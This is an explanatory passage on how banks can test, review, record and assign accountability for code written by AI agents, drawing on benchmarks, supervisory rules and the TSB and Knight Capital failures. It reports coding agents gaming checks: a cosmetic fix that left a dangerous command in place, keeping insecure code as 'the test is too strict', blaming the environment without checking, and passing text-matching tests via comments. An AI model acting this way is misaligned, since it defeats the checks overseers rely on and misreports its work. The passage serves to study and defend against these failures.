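Pipelines usually run the quickest checks first, so that developers learn of simple mistakes in seconds rather than hours. *Static analysis* searches code for patterns that engineers know to be dangerous, so it misses flaws that match none of them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which a scanner called CodeQL found the target flaw in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The scanner therefore missed about three-quarters of the flaws. The samples came from an early version of Copilot, so the proportion may differ now, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that code is safe.

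*Dependency scanning* compares the outside libraries in a change with lists of known flaws and with the bank's approved suppliers, which catches libraries that an agent adds without being asked. *Secrets scanning* looks for passwords and access keys in the code. If the scan finds one after the merge, the bank has to replace it, because deleting the line leaves it in earlier versions of the codebase.

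Functional tests come next, running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do. This stage includes the seven payments and the structural tests that check which parts of a system may call which others. A bank also needs a way to check the tests themselves.

In *mutation testing*, a tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests to see whether any of them fails. If the agent had written three tests for the exemption, covering a €10 payment and a €50 payment with no earlier spending and a €10 payment after €150 of spending, they could easily run every line of the rule. A report on *code coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, would then show 100%. But if somebody planted the seven mistakes in the table, the tests would catch only the wrong grouping, because the other six don't change any test's result. Catching one fault out of seven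 is a much better measure of those tests than their 100% coverage.

Standard tools make simple edits, such as swapping "less than" for "at most", but a person has to plant faults such as an overnight reset. Running a ten-minute set of tests against each of 500 planted faults takes about 83 hours of computing time, so a bank would probably use this method only on the changed lines of its riskiest code.

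Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which measures how securely agents write code. They accepted a security test only if it failed on code with a known flaw and passed on the repaired version. Many existing tests only searched the text of the code, and an agent could pass some of them by adding the right comment. They therefore also pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments, which a computer ignores, and required the test to still fail. Banks could do the same for policy as code by storing, with each rule, an example that the rule must reject.

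The last check is the staged release to a small share of customers. For the payment exemption, engineers should watch the share of payments that go through without authentication, because an overnight reset would raise that share while reducing complaints. They also have to wait long enough to catch a fault that appears after 24 hours, which a one-hour trial would miss. In Kang's example, a change in the strictest tier gets 72 hours of closer monitoring, which would be enough.

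Going back to the old version repairs the program but does not restore the totals lost from temporary memory. The bank could handle the missing totals by authenticating every affected customer at their next payment.

### Why the agent shouldn't write the only tests

As with the overdraft change, an agent's tests can contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a program that imports files uploaded by users. The agent wrote 207 lines of code and 27 checks of its own, which it extended to 33 after finding and fixing a problem with damaged files. The program passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the agent had not guarded against malicious files, which could make the program create objects that the file's author chose.

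Kang argues that a different agent instance should test the code. This works best if the second agent starts from the requirement, not the finished code, but two agents on the same model can still share mistakes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on tasks that involved insecure code. They confirmed that in 170 of 1,030 runs, the result passed the functional checks but was still insecure. Some systems included reviewer agents, but these didn't stop the confirmed failures. Different systems also produced similar insecure code, possibly because they all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. That model is now old, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the reason for the shared mistakes would still apply.

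Using different models seems to help. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models produced working and secure code in 25.1% of tasks, while at least one of the six did so in 44.0%.

Somebody who understands the rule therefore has to write or approve the tests that matter, and agents can add any number of others. The bank should keep the approved tests where the agent can't edit them. It may also want to hide a few, because an agent that can read all seven payments could write code that handles those amounts and gets others wrong.

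### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Recent estimates of how often AI-written code contains security flaws range from about 38% of tasks to more than 75%, mostly because the studies set different tasks. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, regularly tests models on short programming tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, found flaws in about 44% of tasks. By October the figure had fallen to 38%, and the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, passed 73%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026). Most of the improvement was in avoiding cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run their code in other users' browsers. Models made little progress on flaws that require following data through several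 functions to avoid.

Wu and colleagues set much harder tasks. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code at three scales, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Five of the six models produced working code about 90% of the time. But Claude Fable 5, the best of them, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks, so most of its working programs still had the flaw.

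The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases in places where software had already gone wrong, so the rate doesn't apply to a bank's ordinary changes. The benchmark also had no human reviewer. Developers had made the same mistakes in the original projects, so the benchmark can't show whether agents are worse than people. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes an older study in which Copilot repeated past developers' security mistakes less consistently than a human developer would. It also describes a study in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

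When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking agents to make sure the code was secure, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. A bank can easily add that sentence to every agent's instructions. But it hardly helped with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal or which outside addresses a program may contact. Across all six models, agents got the data rules right in 0.7% of attempts and the address rules right in 2.4%. In a bank, such policies include which staff may see a client's trading positions. Someone has to write these policies down before an agent can follow them or a test can check them.

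Coding agents can copy security flaws from existing code into new code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same codebase, one with a flaw in similar code elsewhere and one without it. In real projects written in C and C++, agents produced secure code 35.4% less often on average when the similar code was insecure. That experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, and the effect was much smaller, 3.4%, when agents built a separate web application beside insecure ones. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it. These results give a bank with decades of old code a reason to repair known flaws before agents start copying them, as well as to scan new changes.

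Sun and colleagues found that the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time when asked to review their own flawed code. A separate security review is therefore worth running even with the same model, although it would miss about three in ten of these flaws.

### What agents do when a check fails

Usually an agent reads the error, repairs the code and tries again, which is what the bank wants. But if there is an easier way to get past the check, the agent may take it. In an example from Bai and colleagues, an agent had to repair a program that passed outside input straight to the operating system as a command. The agent added a check on the input's length, renamed some variables and left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed the functional tests because they used only harmless input.

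Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 unsuccessful runs, 20 for each model, and found different patterns of behavior in each model. When Kimi K3's own tests turned up a security problem, the model would leave the code unchanged on the grounds that "the test is too strict". DeepSeek V4 Pro often attributed problems to the environment without running the project's build scripts to check. The experts read only failed runs, so the audit doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

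Permissions can prevent the skipped tests that David Colwell warned about. If the agent can't edit the payment tests, it can't turn a failure into a pass by changing the expected result. When a test is wrong, the agent can propose a correction to the compliance staff who own the file. An agent that keeps trying may eventually find a version that passes for the wrong reason, so the pipeline can also stop it after, for example, three failed attempts and send the change to a person.

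### Duties that a program can't judge

The seven payments test only whether the bank stays within the exemption. Somebody still has to decide how much the bank should use it, because skipping authentication spares customers an interruption but gives thieves more opportunities.

Other duties are even vaguer. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A program can measure related things, such as how many screens it takes to close an account compared with opening one, or whether complaints from older customers rise after a release. It can also compare how often a bank approves loans for two groups of applicants, but people have to assess whether the reasons for a difference make it unfair. A payments system that authenticates customers only through a smartphone app could pass every test in the table and still shut out customers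 without smartphones.

The product manager and the compliance staff normally make these judgments, and the second-line risk function can challenge them. The pipeline can check that the judgments have been made. For example, it can refuse to release a change to fees until a named person has signed an assessment of how it will affect customers, and reject any assessment that is more than a year old. It can't check the quality of the assessments, so the second line still has to read a sample of them.

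### What the bank records

For the faster exemption check, the provenance record might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | "Make the low-value payment check faster", set by engineer A |
| Model | Name and version of the agent and its model |
| Instructions | The prompt, the approved plan and the project's instruction file as it stood that day |
| Change | The code before and after, and the files the agent opened |
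| Tests | First attempt failed test 7; second attempt passed all seven |
| Approver | Engineer B, 3 December, 14:40, with the reason for approving |
| Signature | Engineer B's digital signature on everything above |

The failed attempt is worth keeping because a reader can compare it with the later version and see whether the agent repaired the fault or found a way round the test. Prompts and error messages may contain customer data, so the bank also has to control who can read the records.

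Kang's framework, published in June 2026, lists the evidence for each of its three tiers. Tier 1 is the strictest, and in Tier 3 the pipeline releases changes without human approval.

| Evidence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of how the task got its tier | Required | Required | Required | Auditability |
| Trace of how the agent generated the code | Required | Required | Required | Explainability |
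| Identity of the human reviewer | Required | Required | Not required | Accountability |
| Security scan results | Required | Required | Required | Cyber controls |
| Test results | Required | Required | Required | Evaluation |
| Authorisation to deploy | Signed | Signed | Automatic | Approval |
| Monitoring record | Required | Required | Required | Ongoing risk |
| Anomaly detection | Required | Required | Required | Continuous management |

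For Tier 1, Kang also wants a record of the times of the review, the reviewer's reasons and any corrections the reviewer made to the plan. No bank or supervisor has tested the framework, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, Kang's description of Tier 3 leaves out the security scan and the generation trace that the table requires. A bank should follow the table, because nobody looks at a Tier 3 change before release.

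The table also has no entry for the person who set the task. The EU's Article 17 effectively requires somebody else to approve the change, and the pipeline can't check this without the task-setter's name. Once the name is recorded, the rule can be enforced as policy as code, with the pipeline blocking any release where the same person directed the agent and approved the change. Tier 3 changes also need a named person who is accountable for them, probably the system owner.

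Records are useful only if nobody can quietly change them. Kang proposes storage that allows new entries but no edits, together with a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and altering one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, the computer calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint together:

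fingerprint of record 42 = hash(record 42 + fingerprint of record 41)

If somebody changes the approver in record 41 from engineer A to engineer B, the record's fingerprint will no longer match the one the computer used for record 42, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. Somebody who could rewrite the whole store could also recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the most recent records. To guard against this, the bank can send the latest fingerprint to internal audit every day. The forger would also need B's private key to produce B's digital signature. None of these measures helps if the information was false when the bank first recorded it.

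### What an auditor can reconstruct

With complete records, an auditor can see which code ran on a given day, who asked for it, what instructions the agent had, which tests the code passed and who approved it. The auditor can also rerun the tests on the old code. Much of this needs no programming skill, which matters because APRA found that many audit teams lack the skills to assess AI-generated code. The auditor can also use a program to check the approver on all 10,000 of a year's changes instead of a sample of fifty.

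The auditor can't rerun the agent and expect the same code, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. QA Financial reports that BaFin, the German supervisor, warned about suppliers who change their models without announcing it, so even the version number in the record may not identify exactly what ran.

An agent's inability to reproduce its code exactly matters less than it seems to, because auditors need the code it produced, which the bank has kept. They have never asked engineers to reproduce a program line for line, and an engineer who wrote one by hand two years ago couldn't do so either.

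The agent's reasons for writing the code that way are harder to recover. An auditor could ask the agent. When Sun and colleagues asked agents about flawed code, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the codebase. That answer gives an investigator somewhere to look, but the model produces it afterwards, and it may not be the real cause. An approved plan or decision record written before the code is better evidence. The records also can't show how carefully engineer B read the change.

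### Whether to label AI-written code

Mazareanu (2026), in *Is AI-generated code allowed in a bank?*, argues that a Swiss bank may use any code whose origin, review and approval it can prove. Mazareanu expects an auditor to ask which AI tools the bank uses, which parts of a change came from AI, where a person reviewed them, what data went to the model's supplier, and whether the bank can reconstruct the approval months later. The auditor will also want records showing that people used the review gate, because a screenshot of the pipeline's settings shows only that the gate existed. Mazareanu works for a company that sells software modernisation, but the questions are sensible and a bank could ask itself the same ones.

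The best reason to label code with the model version that wrote it is that the same fault can recur throughout that version's work. If a bank discovers that one version regularly mishandles rounding, it will want to find everything that version wrote. If the bank makes 200,000 changes a year, AI writes 47% of them, and the bank used the faulty version for one month, the labels would narrow the search to about 7,800 changes.

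Labelling every line is much less practical. When an engineer accepts ten lines from an assistant, rewrites four and moves the rest, there is no useful way to say which lines are the AI's. If a label also brings extra review, engineers have a reason to leave it off. Labels can also weaken responsibility. Acharya (2025), in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices*, points out that developers may accept code they haven't worked through, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for it. Mazareanu thinks that a record naming only the AI would fail an audit.

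A bank would do best to record which tool and model were used for each change, without labelling individual lines, and to put all code through the same checks. The seven test payments are just as useful for catching an engineer's mistakes. NYDFS, the New York supervisor, asked firms to consider additional testing for AI-generated code, and a bank can meet that request by testing all its code to the higher standard. Treating AI-written code as a special risk would also draw attention away from the older code that agents copy.

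### How BNY redesigned its pipeline

BNY assumed that AI would produce far more code than its existing process could handle. Jason Valentino, whose job there includes compliance in software development, told DX that his team asked every group involved, from product research to production releases, what would fail if the number of pull requests tripled. The team then listed every task in the process on a spreadsheet and noted whether it was manual, partly automated or fully automated, whether it could handle three times the volume, and how developers felt about it. People had begun complaining about peer review because of the amount of code arriving, though nobody had a year earlier.

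The team found three ways to use AI. Engineers use coding tools at their own discretion. Agents run by themselves on tedious jobs, such as sorting out simple access requests or repairing a failed build. The pipeline triggers AI at fixed points, such as when somebody submits a pull request. Valentino expects most of the benefit from the third, partly because it runs every time and leaves evidence. It would not be a good answer to tell a supervisor that the bank's engineers may use AI for reviews if they choose.

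BNY wants fixed rules to sort incoming pull requests. AI would work with the engineer to merge a small, routine change, while a pull request of 75,000 lines would go to people. For now, engineers start AI reviews themselves. The bank is also working towards automatically approving change tickets, the formal requests to release software, when the dependency and security scans are clean, the release falls within the permitted hours, and the team hasn't recently caused a major incident. These approval rules involve no AI, and BNY hasn't yet introduced them widely.

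The bank also had to rewrite its policies, which assumed that people did every step. Valentino gave the example of having to "scratch that word human" from a policy on review. A colleague from the second line of defence helps to design the new controls, so that the risk function hears about a change before engineers want to switch an old control off. Article 17 would give an EU bank less freedom here.

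Valentino estimates that AI now writes about 47% of BNY's code. Developers commit code about twice as often as in 2024, but the number of releases hasn't doubled. Valentino called the year one of the bank's most stable and said that a long-standing problem with low test coverage had disappeared. Those are the bank's own observations, and code coverage is a poor measure of whether tests would catch a mistake. Valentino also suspected that engineers were redoing more work but hadn't found evidence of it in the data.

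The weakest part of the plan is sorting changes by size, which would have sent the forty-line payment retry to the AI reviewer. Valentino wants teams to be able to add their own rules to the bank's. A payments team would need a rule that sends any change to code that calls the ledger to a person, however short the change.

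## Who answers when the code fails

Some faults will get through even a good pipeline, and somebody then has to answer for them to customers, supervisors and the bank's board. The coding agent can't, because an AI system has no legal personality in English law, which means nobody can sue or prosecute it, according to *The Mills Review*, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance.

### From the developer to the vendor

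The forty lines a coding agent wrote for the payment retry let about 200 payments a day skip sanctions screening. If one of those payments reached a sanctioned company, several people and organisations could each have to answer for part of the failure. Two UK supervisors could act: the FCA, which oversees how banks treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks' financial soundness.

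| Who | Answers for | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set the task | The request and the code they submitted | The bank; in the UK also the FCA or PRA | Discipline or dismissal; in principle a fine or ban |
| Reviewer | The approval | The same | The same |
| System owner | The design and its known risks | The same | The same |
| Senior manager | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | FCA and PRA | Fine, public censure or ban |
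| Board | Overall control of technology risk | Supervisors and shareholders | Removal; in some countries personal fines |
| Bank | The breach and customers' losses | Supervisors and courts | Fines, orders and compensation |
| AI vendor | What its contract promises | The bank, and in a few cases supervisors | Damages, usually up to a cap |

The UK's conduct rules require almost all bank staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, so the FCA could fine the engineer or the reviewer personally. But both are much more likely to answer to their employer. For example, Deutsche Bank's rule that developers are accountable for every line of code was set by the bank, not by a regulator.

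A bank can be liable for a software failure even if nobody identifies who caused it. UK sanctions authorities can fine a bank that didn't know it was making a banned payment. A customer who loses money claims against the bank, which can't refer the customer to the developer or the AI company instead. In the EU, DORA also allows for national penalties on a bank's board members.

### How the UK names managers in advance

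After a failure in a large organisation, each manager can often show that the decision belonged to somebody else. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, aims to assign responsibility beforehand. It defines numbered senior management functions, and nobody may take one at a bank without a regulator's approval. Each holder has a *statement of responsibilities* that sets out what that person answers for.

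If the bank breaks a rule, the FCA or PRA can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. The supervisor must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent the breach, so a failure alone does not make the manager liable. The supervisor can impose a fine of any size or ban the manager from the industry. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

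If the retry ran for a month and the FCA questioned the bank's chief operations officer, the officer would not need to have read the forty lines. The FCA would want to know whether the bank had a rule sending payments changes to an independent reviewer, whether the officer knew how many changes each reviewer handled, and what the officer did when that number grew. Provenance records help prove these steps, but records of reviewers approving payments code in two minutes would help the FCA's case.

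Technology is usually the responsibility of the chief operations function, SMF24, because its holder normally runs the bank's systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the same for AI at many firms, since the FCA and PRA told a parliamentary committee that they saw no need for a dedicated AI function. But the statement of responsibilities matters more than the job title. Either the head of trading or the chief operations officer could be responsible for the trader's home-made screen, and a bank that hasn't decided which leaves the kind of gap the regime is meant to close. The manager responsible for financial crime controls might also have to answer for the retry.

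The government, the FCA and the PRA have since been trimming the regime to reduce its burden on firms. The two regulators published their final rule changes on 22 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. The changes leave the basic idea in place.

### What the Mills Review kept

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026. He concluded that the UK's framework didn't need replacing. According to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the review proposes no new senior manager role for AI, and no respondent wanted a different model of accountability.

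The review classifies uses of AI by the person's role. An "Operator" uses AI as a tool, a "Collaborator" works alongside it, and a "Consultant" takes its recommendation and decides. Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime works well for these three roles. An "Approver" authorises what the AI has prepared, which makes oversight harder. An "Observer" monitors an AI that acts by itself within set limits, and Mills expects "meaningful human control" to be hard to demonstrate in this role.

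Mills was writing about financial services, but the scale fits coding tools closely. A developer who accepts a few lines from a coding assistant is an Operator or a Collaborator. An engineer who approves a coding agent's pull request is an Approver. Mills expects difficulty at this stage, and many banks have already reached it. If a bank lets the pipeline release low-risk changes without approval, as Kang proposes, its engineers become Observers of those changes.

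Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous. Firms had said that clearer guidance would make them more confident about adopting AI. The review also gives a reason to keep liability personal. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager who could lose their career would find the penalty harder to dismiss.

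The FCA published a good practice paper, *AI in financial services*, on 19 October 2026, after Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for examples. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the paper contains 20 short case studies and covers AI tools that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in other systems. The FCA proposed no new rules.

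The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the paper's good examples include senior managers who take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas and seek expertise where they need it. The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Banks could easily make this mistake with coding tools, which can reach thousands of developers within months.

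Firms must also report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It isn't clear whether that includes faults in ordinary software that an AI tool wrote. The retry, for instance, involved no AI once it was running.

In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, the lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the paper does little to clarify what the FCA expects. The complaint is fair for software, where past cases are a better guide than the FCA's examples. A chief operations officer could read those examples and still not know whether twelve minutes is a reasonable time to review a change to a payments system.

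### TSB and the supplier's letter

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. The technical causes were largely problems with configuration, capacity and coding. In December 2022 the PRA and FCA fined TSB £48.65 million.

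In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling, the Bank of England announced. Abarca held SMF18, a general function for responsibilities that the other functions don't cover, rather than SMF24. His statement of responsibilities included the bank's technology and its main technology supplier.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca concerns assurances that a platform was ready, rather than any particular line of code. TSB had hired SABIS, a technology company in the same group, to build and run the platform, and SABIS relied on other suppliers. Seventeen days before TSB moved to the platform, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the suppliers' confirmations contained caveats. The PRA described these assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good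 intention or expectation".

Abarca nevertheless told TSB's decision-makers, in one paragraph, that SABIS was ready and its letter was reliable. The letter wasn't attached, and the board never received it. Abarca hadn't checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' confirmations, and hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller launches. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps, although he had been instrumental in postponing the move the year before.

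A senior manager at a bank that uses coding agents also receives assurances from whoever did the work. The agent reports that the tests pass, an AI reviewer reports no serious issues, and a release manager passes both reports on. If the senior manager then tells the board that the software is safe, the PRA could ask what the manager knew about the faults those tools tend to miss. A good answer would be the results of planting known faults in the code to see whether the tools caught them. Citing the reviewer's approval would be about as weak an answer as citing SABIS's letter.

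The comparison has limits. SABIS was a company with a contract, and the PRA's outsourcing rules applied to it. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the PRA blamed Abarca for an assurance he gave himself, and that it remained to be seen whether a senior manager could be liable for the failings of people further down. That question would arise at a bank whose reviewers had approved hundreds of agents' changes without reading them.

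### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described the cause in an October 2013 order.

Knight's system for sending orders to stock exchanges still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code for the system and reused the flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched the old function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. When the market opened, flagged orders that reached that server triggered the old function. It had once counted the shares it bought so that it would stop at the right number, but engineers had moved the counter years earlier and never retested the function. The system sent millions of orders into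 the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which caused the old function to run there too.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million and charged no individual. Its case was that Knight lacked adequate controls to stop bad orders and had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC didn't need to decide who had written the faulty code or why, so a firm whose AI agent had written the new code would have faced the same case. The order also found fault with the chief executive's annual certification of the firm's controls, so the SEC still looked for a person who had vouched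 for the system.

A modern delivery pipeline would probably have prevented the missed server, because it installs the same version everywhere and reports any server that differs. The reused flag is more worrying. An agent that needs to mark orders might well pick a flag that appears unused, and a reviewer who sees only the changed lines has no reason to think of a function idle for nine years. But an agent can also search the codebase for every use of the flag, which few reviewers have time to do by hand, so a bank should make that search part of the task.

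### Registering the designer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, tightened its rules after several failures of automated trading. Since January 2017, anyone at a broker who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares must register as a securities trader and pass an exam. The person who supervises that work day to day must do the same. FINRA can fine, suspend or bar people in either role.

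Under FINRA's guidance, a lead developer who directs a team turning a head trader's idea into code must register, but the juniors who write parts of the code generally need not. This would hardly change if coding agents replaced the juniors, because the rule depends on responsibility for the design rather than on writing the code. The rule could cover more people than a firm expects, because a trader who has an agent build a complete strategy has no lead developer to share the responsibility with.

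The rule covers brokers and share trading, so it wouldn't apply to a bank's payments software. The exam is also about trading rules and doesn't test whether candidates can judge code. Still, a bank could copy the idea by letting only named, tested people direct agents on its most dangerous systems. A related UK rule requires firms to certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms for use are fit to do so.

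### The higher bar for findings in the US

The US has no general equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. Federal agencies can fine or ban individual bank directors, officers and employees, but they have to establish after the event who did what. In 2020 the OCC banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, and fined him $17.5 million over staff opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. New York comes closer to the UK model by requiring a firm's most senior executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement on compliance with the state's cybersecurity regulation.

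US examiners usually issue a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a formal finding that the bank's management has to correct, long before any fine. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have made MRAs harder to issue with a joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), in force since 2 November. The rule also gives the first binding definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for an enforcement order.

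The definition has two parts, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The bank must have departed from what the industry accepts as prudent. The practice must also have done material damage to the bank's finances already, or be likely, if it goes on, to do so or to expose the deposit insurance fund to a material loss. For matters requiring attention (MRAs), examiners must prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies and processes, as Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs* explains. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

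Poor code review is a process weakness that may cause no losses for years. Suppose an examiner finds that engineers at a large national bank spend two minutes approving each change that agents make to payments code, and nothing has gone wrong so far. The examiner would have to argue that this practice is likely to cause material financial harm. If the bank earns $20 billion a year, a loss the size of Knight's would equal about eight days' profit. The same loss would wipe out many small banks, so the rule may leave examiners less able to criticize weak review at the banks that use the most coding agents.

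There is a reasonable case for the rule. Examiners who write up every missing document distract a bank from the risks that could ruin it, and under the version the agencies proposed in 2025, they could still make suggestions that a bank was free to ignore. But Knight's missing second check also looked like a paperwork problem until the code failed. An examiner who found it in July 2012 could have shown a departure from good practice, but would have struggled to show that a disaster was likely.

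A UK supervisor can do more at the same point. It can ask the chief operations officer what steps the bank has taken, and the officer knows that the answer may later have personal consequences, but neither system guarantees that anyone will ask in time.

### No published case yet

As of early December 2026, no supervisor appears to have published a sanction against a financial firm over AI-written code, and no bank appears to have publicly blamed an outage on such code.

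That is weak evidence that the code is safe. The PRA fined TSB four years and eight months after the migration, and Abarca almost five years after it. At TSB's pace, a failure in January 2026 would lead to a fine in September 2030. Knight's case took 14 months. Banks also rarely publish enough detail about an outage's causes to show who or what wrote the faulty line, and they may not know themselves unless they keep provenance records.

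The first enforcement order over a failure in AI-written bank software may barely mention AI. The PRA could have pointed to coding faults at TSB, but it based its case on the oversight of a supplier. The SEC based its case against Knight on missing controls. A bank whose AI agent causes a serious failure will probably face a case about who approved the change, what they checked and how the bank limited the damage.

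### What the vendors accept

A bank that loses money because of a faulty change might try to recover it from the company that sold it the coding agent, but standard contracts make that difficult. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 public documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The vendors generally give customers the rights to the generated code and leave them responsible for whether it works and is legal.

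OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate. GitHub's Copilot terms make users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit's terms require users to cover losses the company suffers because of their use of its platform.

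Vendors that offer protection attach conditions to it. OpenAI covers business customers against certain claims over its output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and not for test versions of its services. An engineering team that turns off a filter because it slows the agent down could therefore lose the bank its cover without the lawyers knowing.

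Treude thinks this division made sense when a person closely supervised the tool, but fits less well when an agent plans and carries out large changes. The study covers public terms, several of them for consumers, whereas a large bank will have negotiated its own. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, reports that the terms it examined made users solely responsible for outputs without explaining how to control them.

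Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared vendors' terms with what their products do. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that can assess a pull request's risk and approve it if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. The customer is then responsible for a judgement that none of its staff made but that the platform records as an approval. GitHub is stricter with its own agent, which can't approve or merge its own pull requests. The person who asked the agent for a pull request can't approve it either.

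Customers could turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass 13 of the 15 mechanisms that force a check before work continues. Farrag and Saber found no record that showed whether the customer had done the checking that the terms require. The documents cover four tools at one point in time, and they describe what the products allow, not what banks do with them. GitHub's audit log keeps the record of a review for 180 days, while Abarca's fine came almost five years after the migration. A bank that relied on the log would have lost its best evidence of reasonable steps long before anyone asked for it, so banks need to copy these records into their own storage.

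Banks, especially the biggest, can negotiate liability terms, but they are unlikely to get a vendor to insure their software. Suppose a bank pays $20 million a year for a coding agent, with the vendor's liability capped at twice that fee. If the agent caused a loss as large as Knight's, the $40 million would cover less than 9% of it, and the bank would first have to prove that the vendor was at fault even though the bank's own reviewer had approved the code.

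Other contract terms are probably worth more than a higher liability cap. A bank can ask for notice before the vendor changes a model, the right to stay on a fixed version for a time, prompt warning of security incidents, a ban on training models with its code, and access to logs for investigations. EU banks have extra leverage because their technology vendors must accept the contract terms that DORA requires, including help with incidents and, where the service supports a critical function, rights to inspect the supplier.

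Supervisors can oversee a few vendors directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the Bank of England, PRA and FCA then oversee its services to the sector. Mills points out that this complements a bank's own responsibilities without replacing them. The regime is also about the resilience of the supplier's service, so it would be a poor fit for a coding agent that stays online all year but writes one disastrous change.

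### Whether the reviewer takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. The technology and the organisation behind it receive little of the blame.

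A code reviewer could easily be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. The bank decides how many agents to run, the vendor decides how they work, and a product manager sets the deadline. The reviewer might then get forty pull requests to review in eight hours, which is more than anyone could review properly. When one of the changes fails, the record shows that the reviewer approved it, so the reviewer seems to have failed at a simple task. Farrag and Saber cite a paper that calls this "ritual review", in which the reviewer's decision is no longer based on their understanding of the change.

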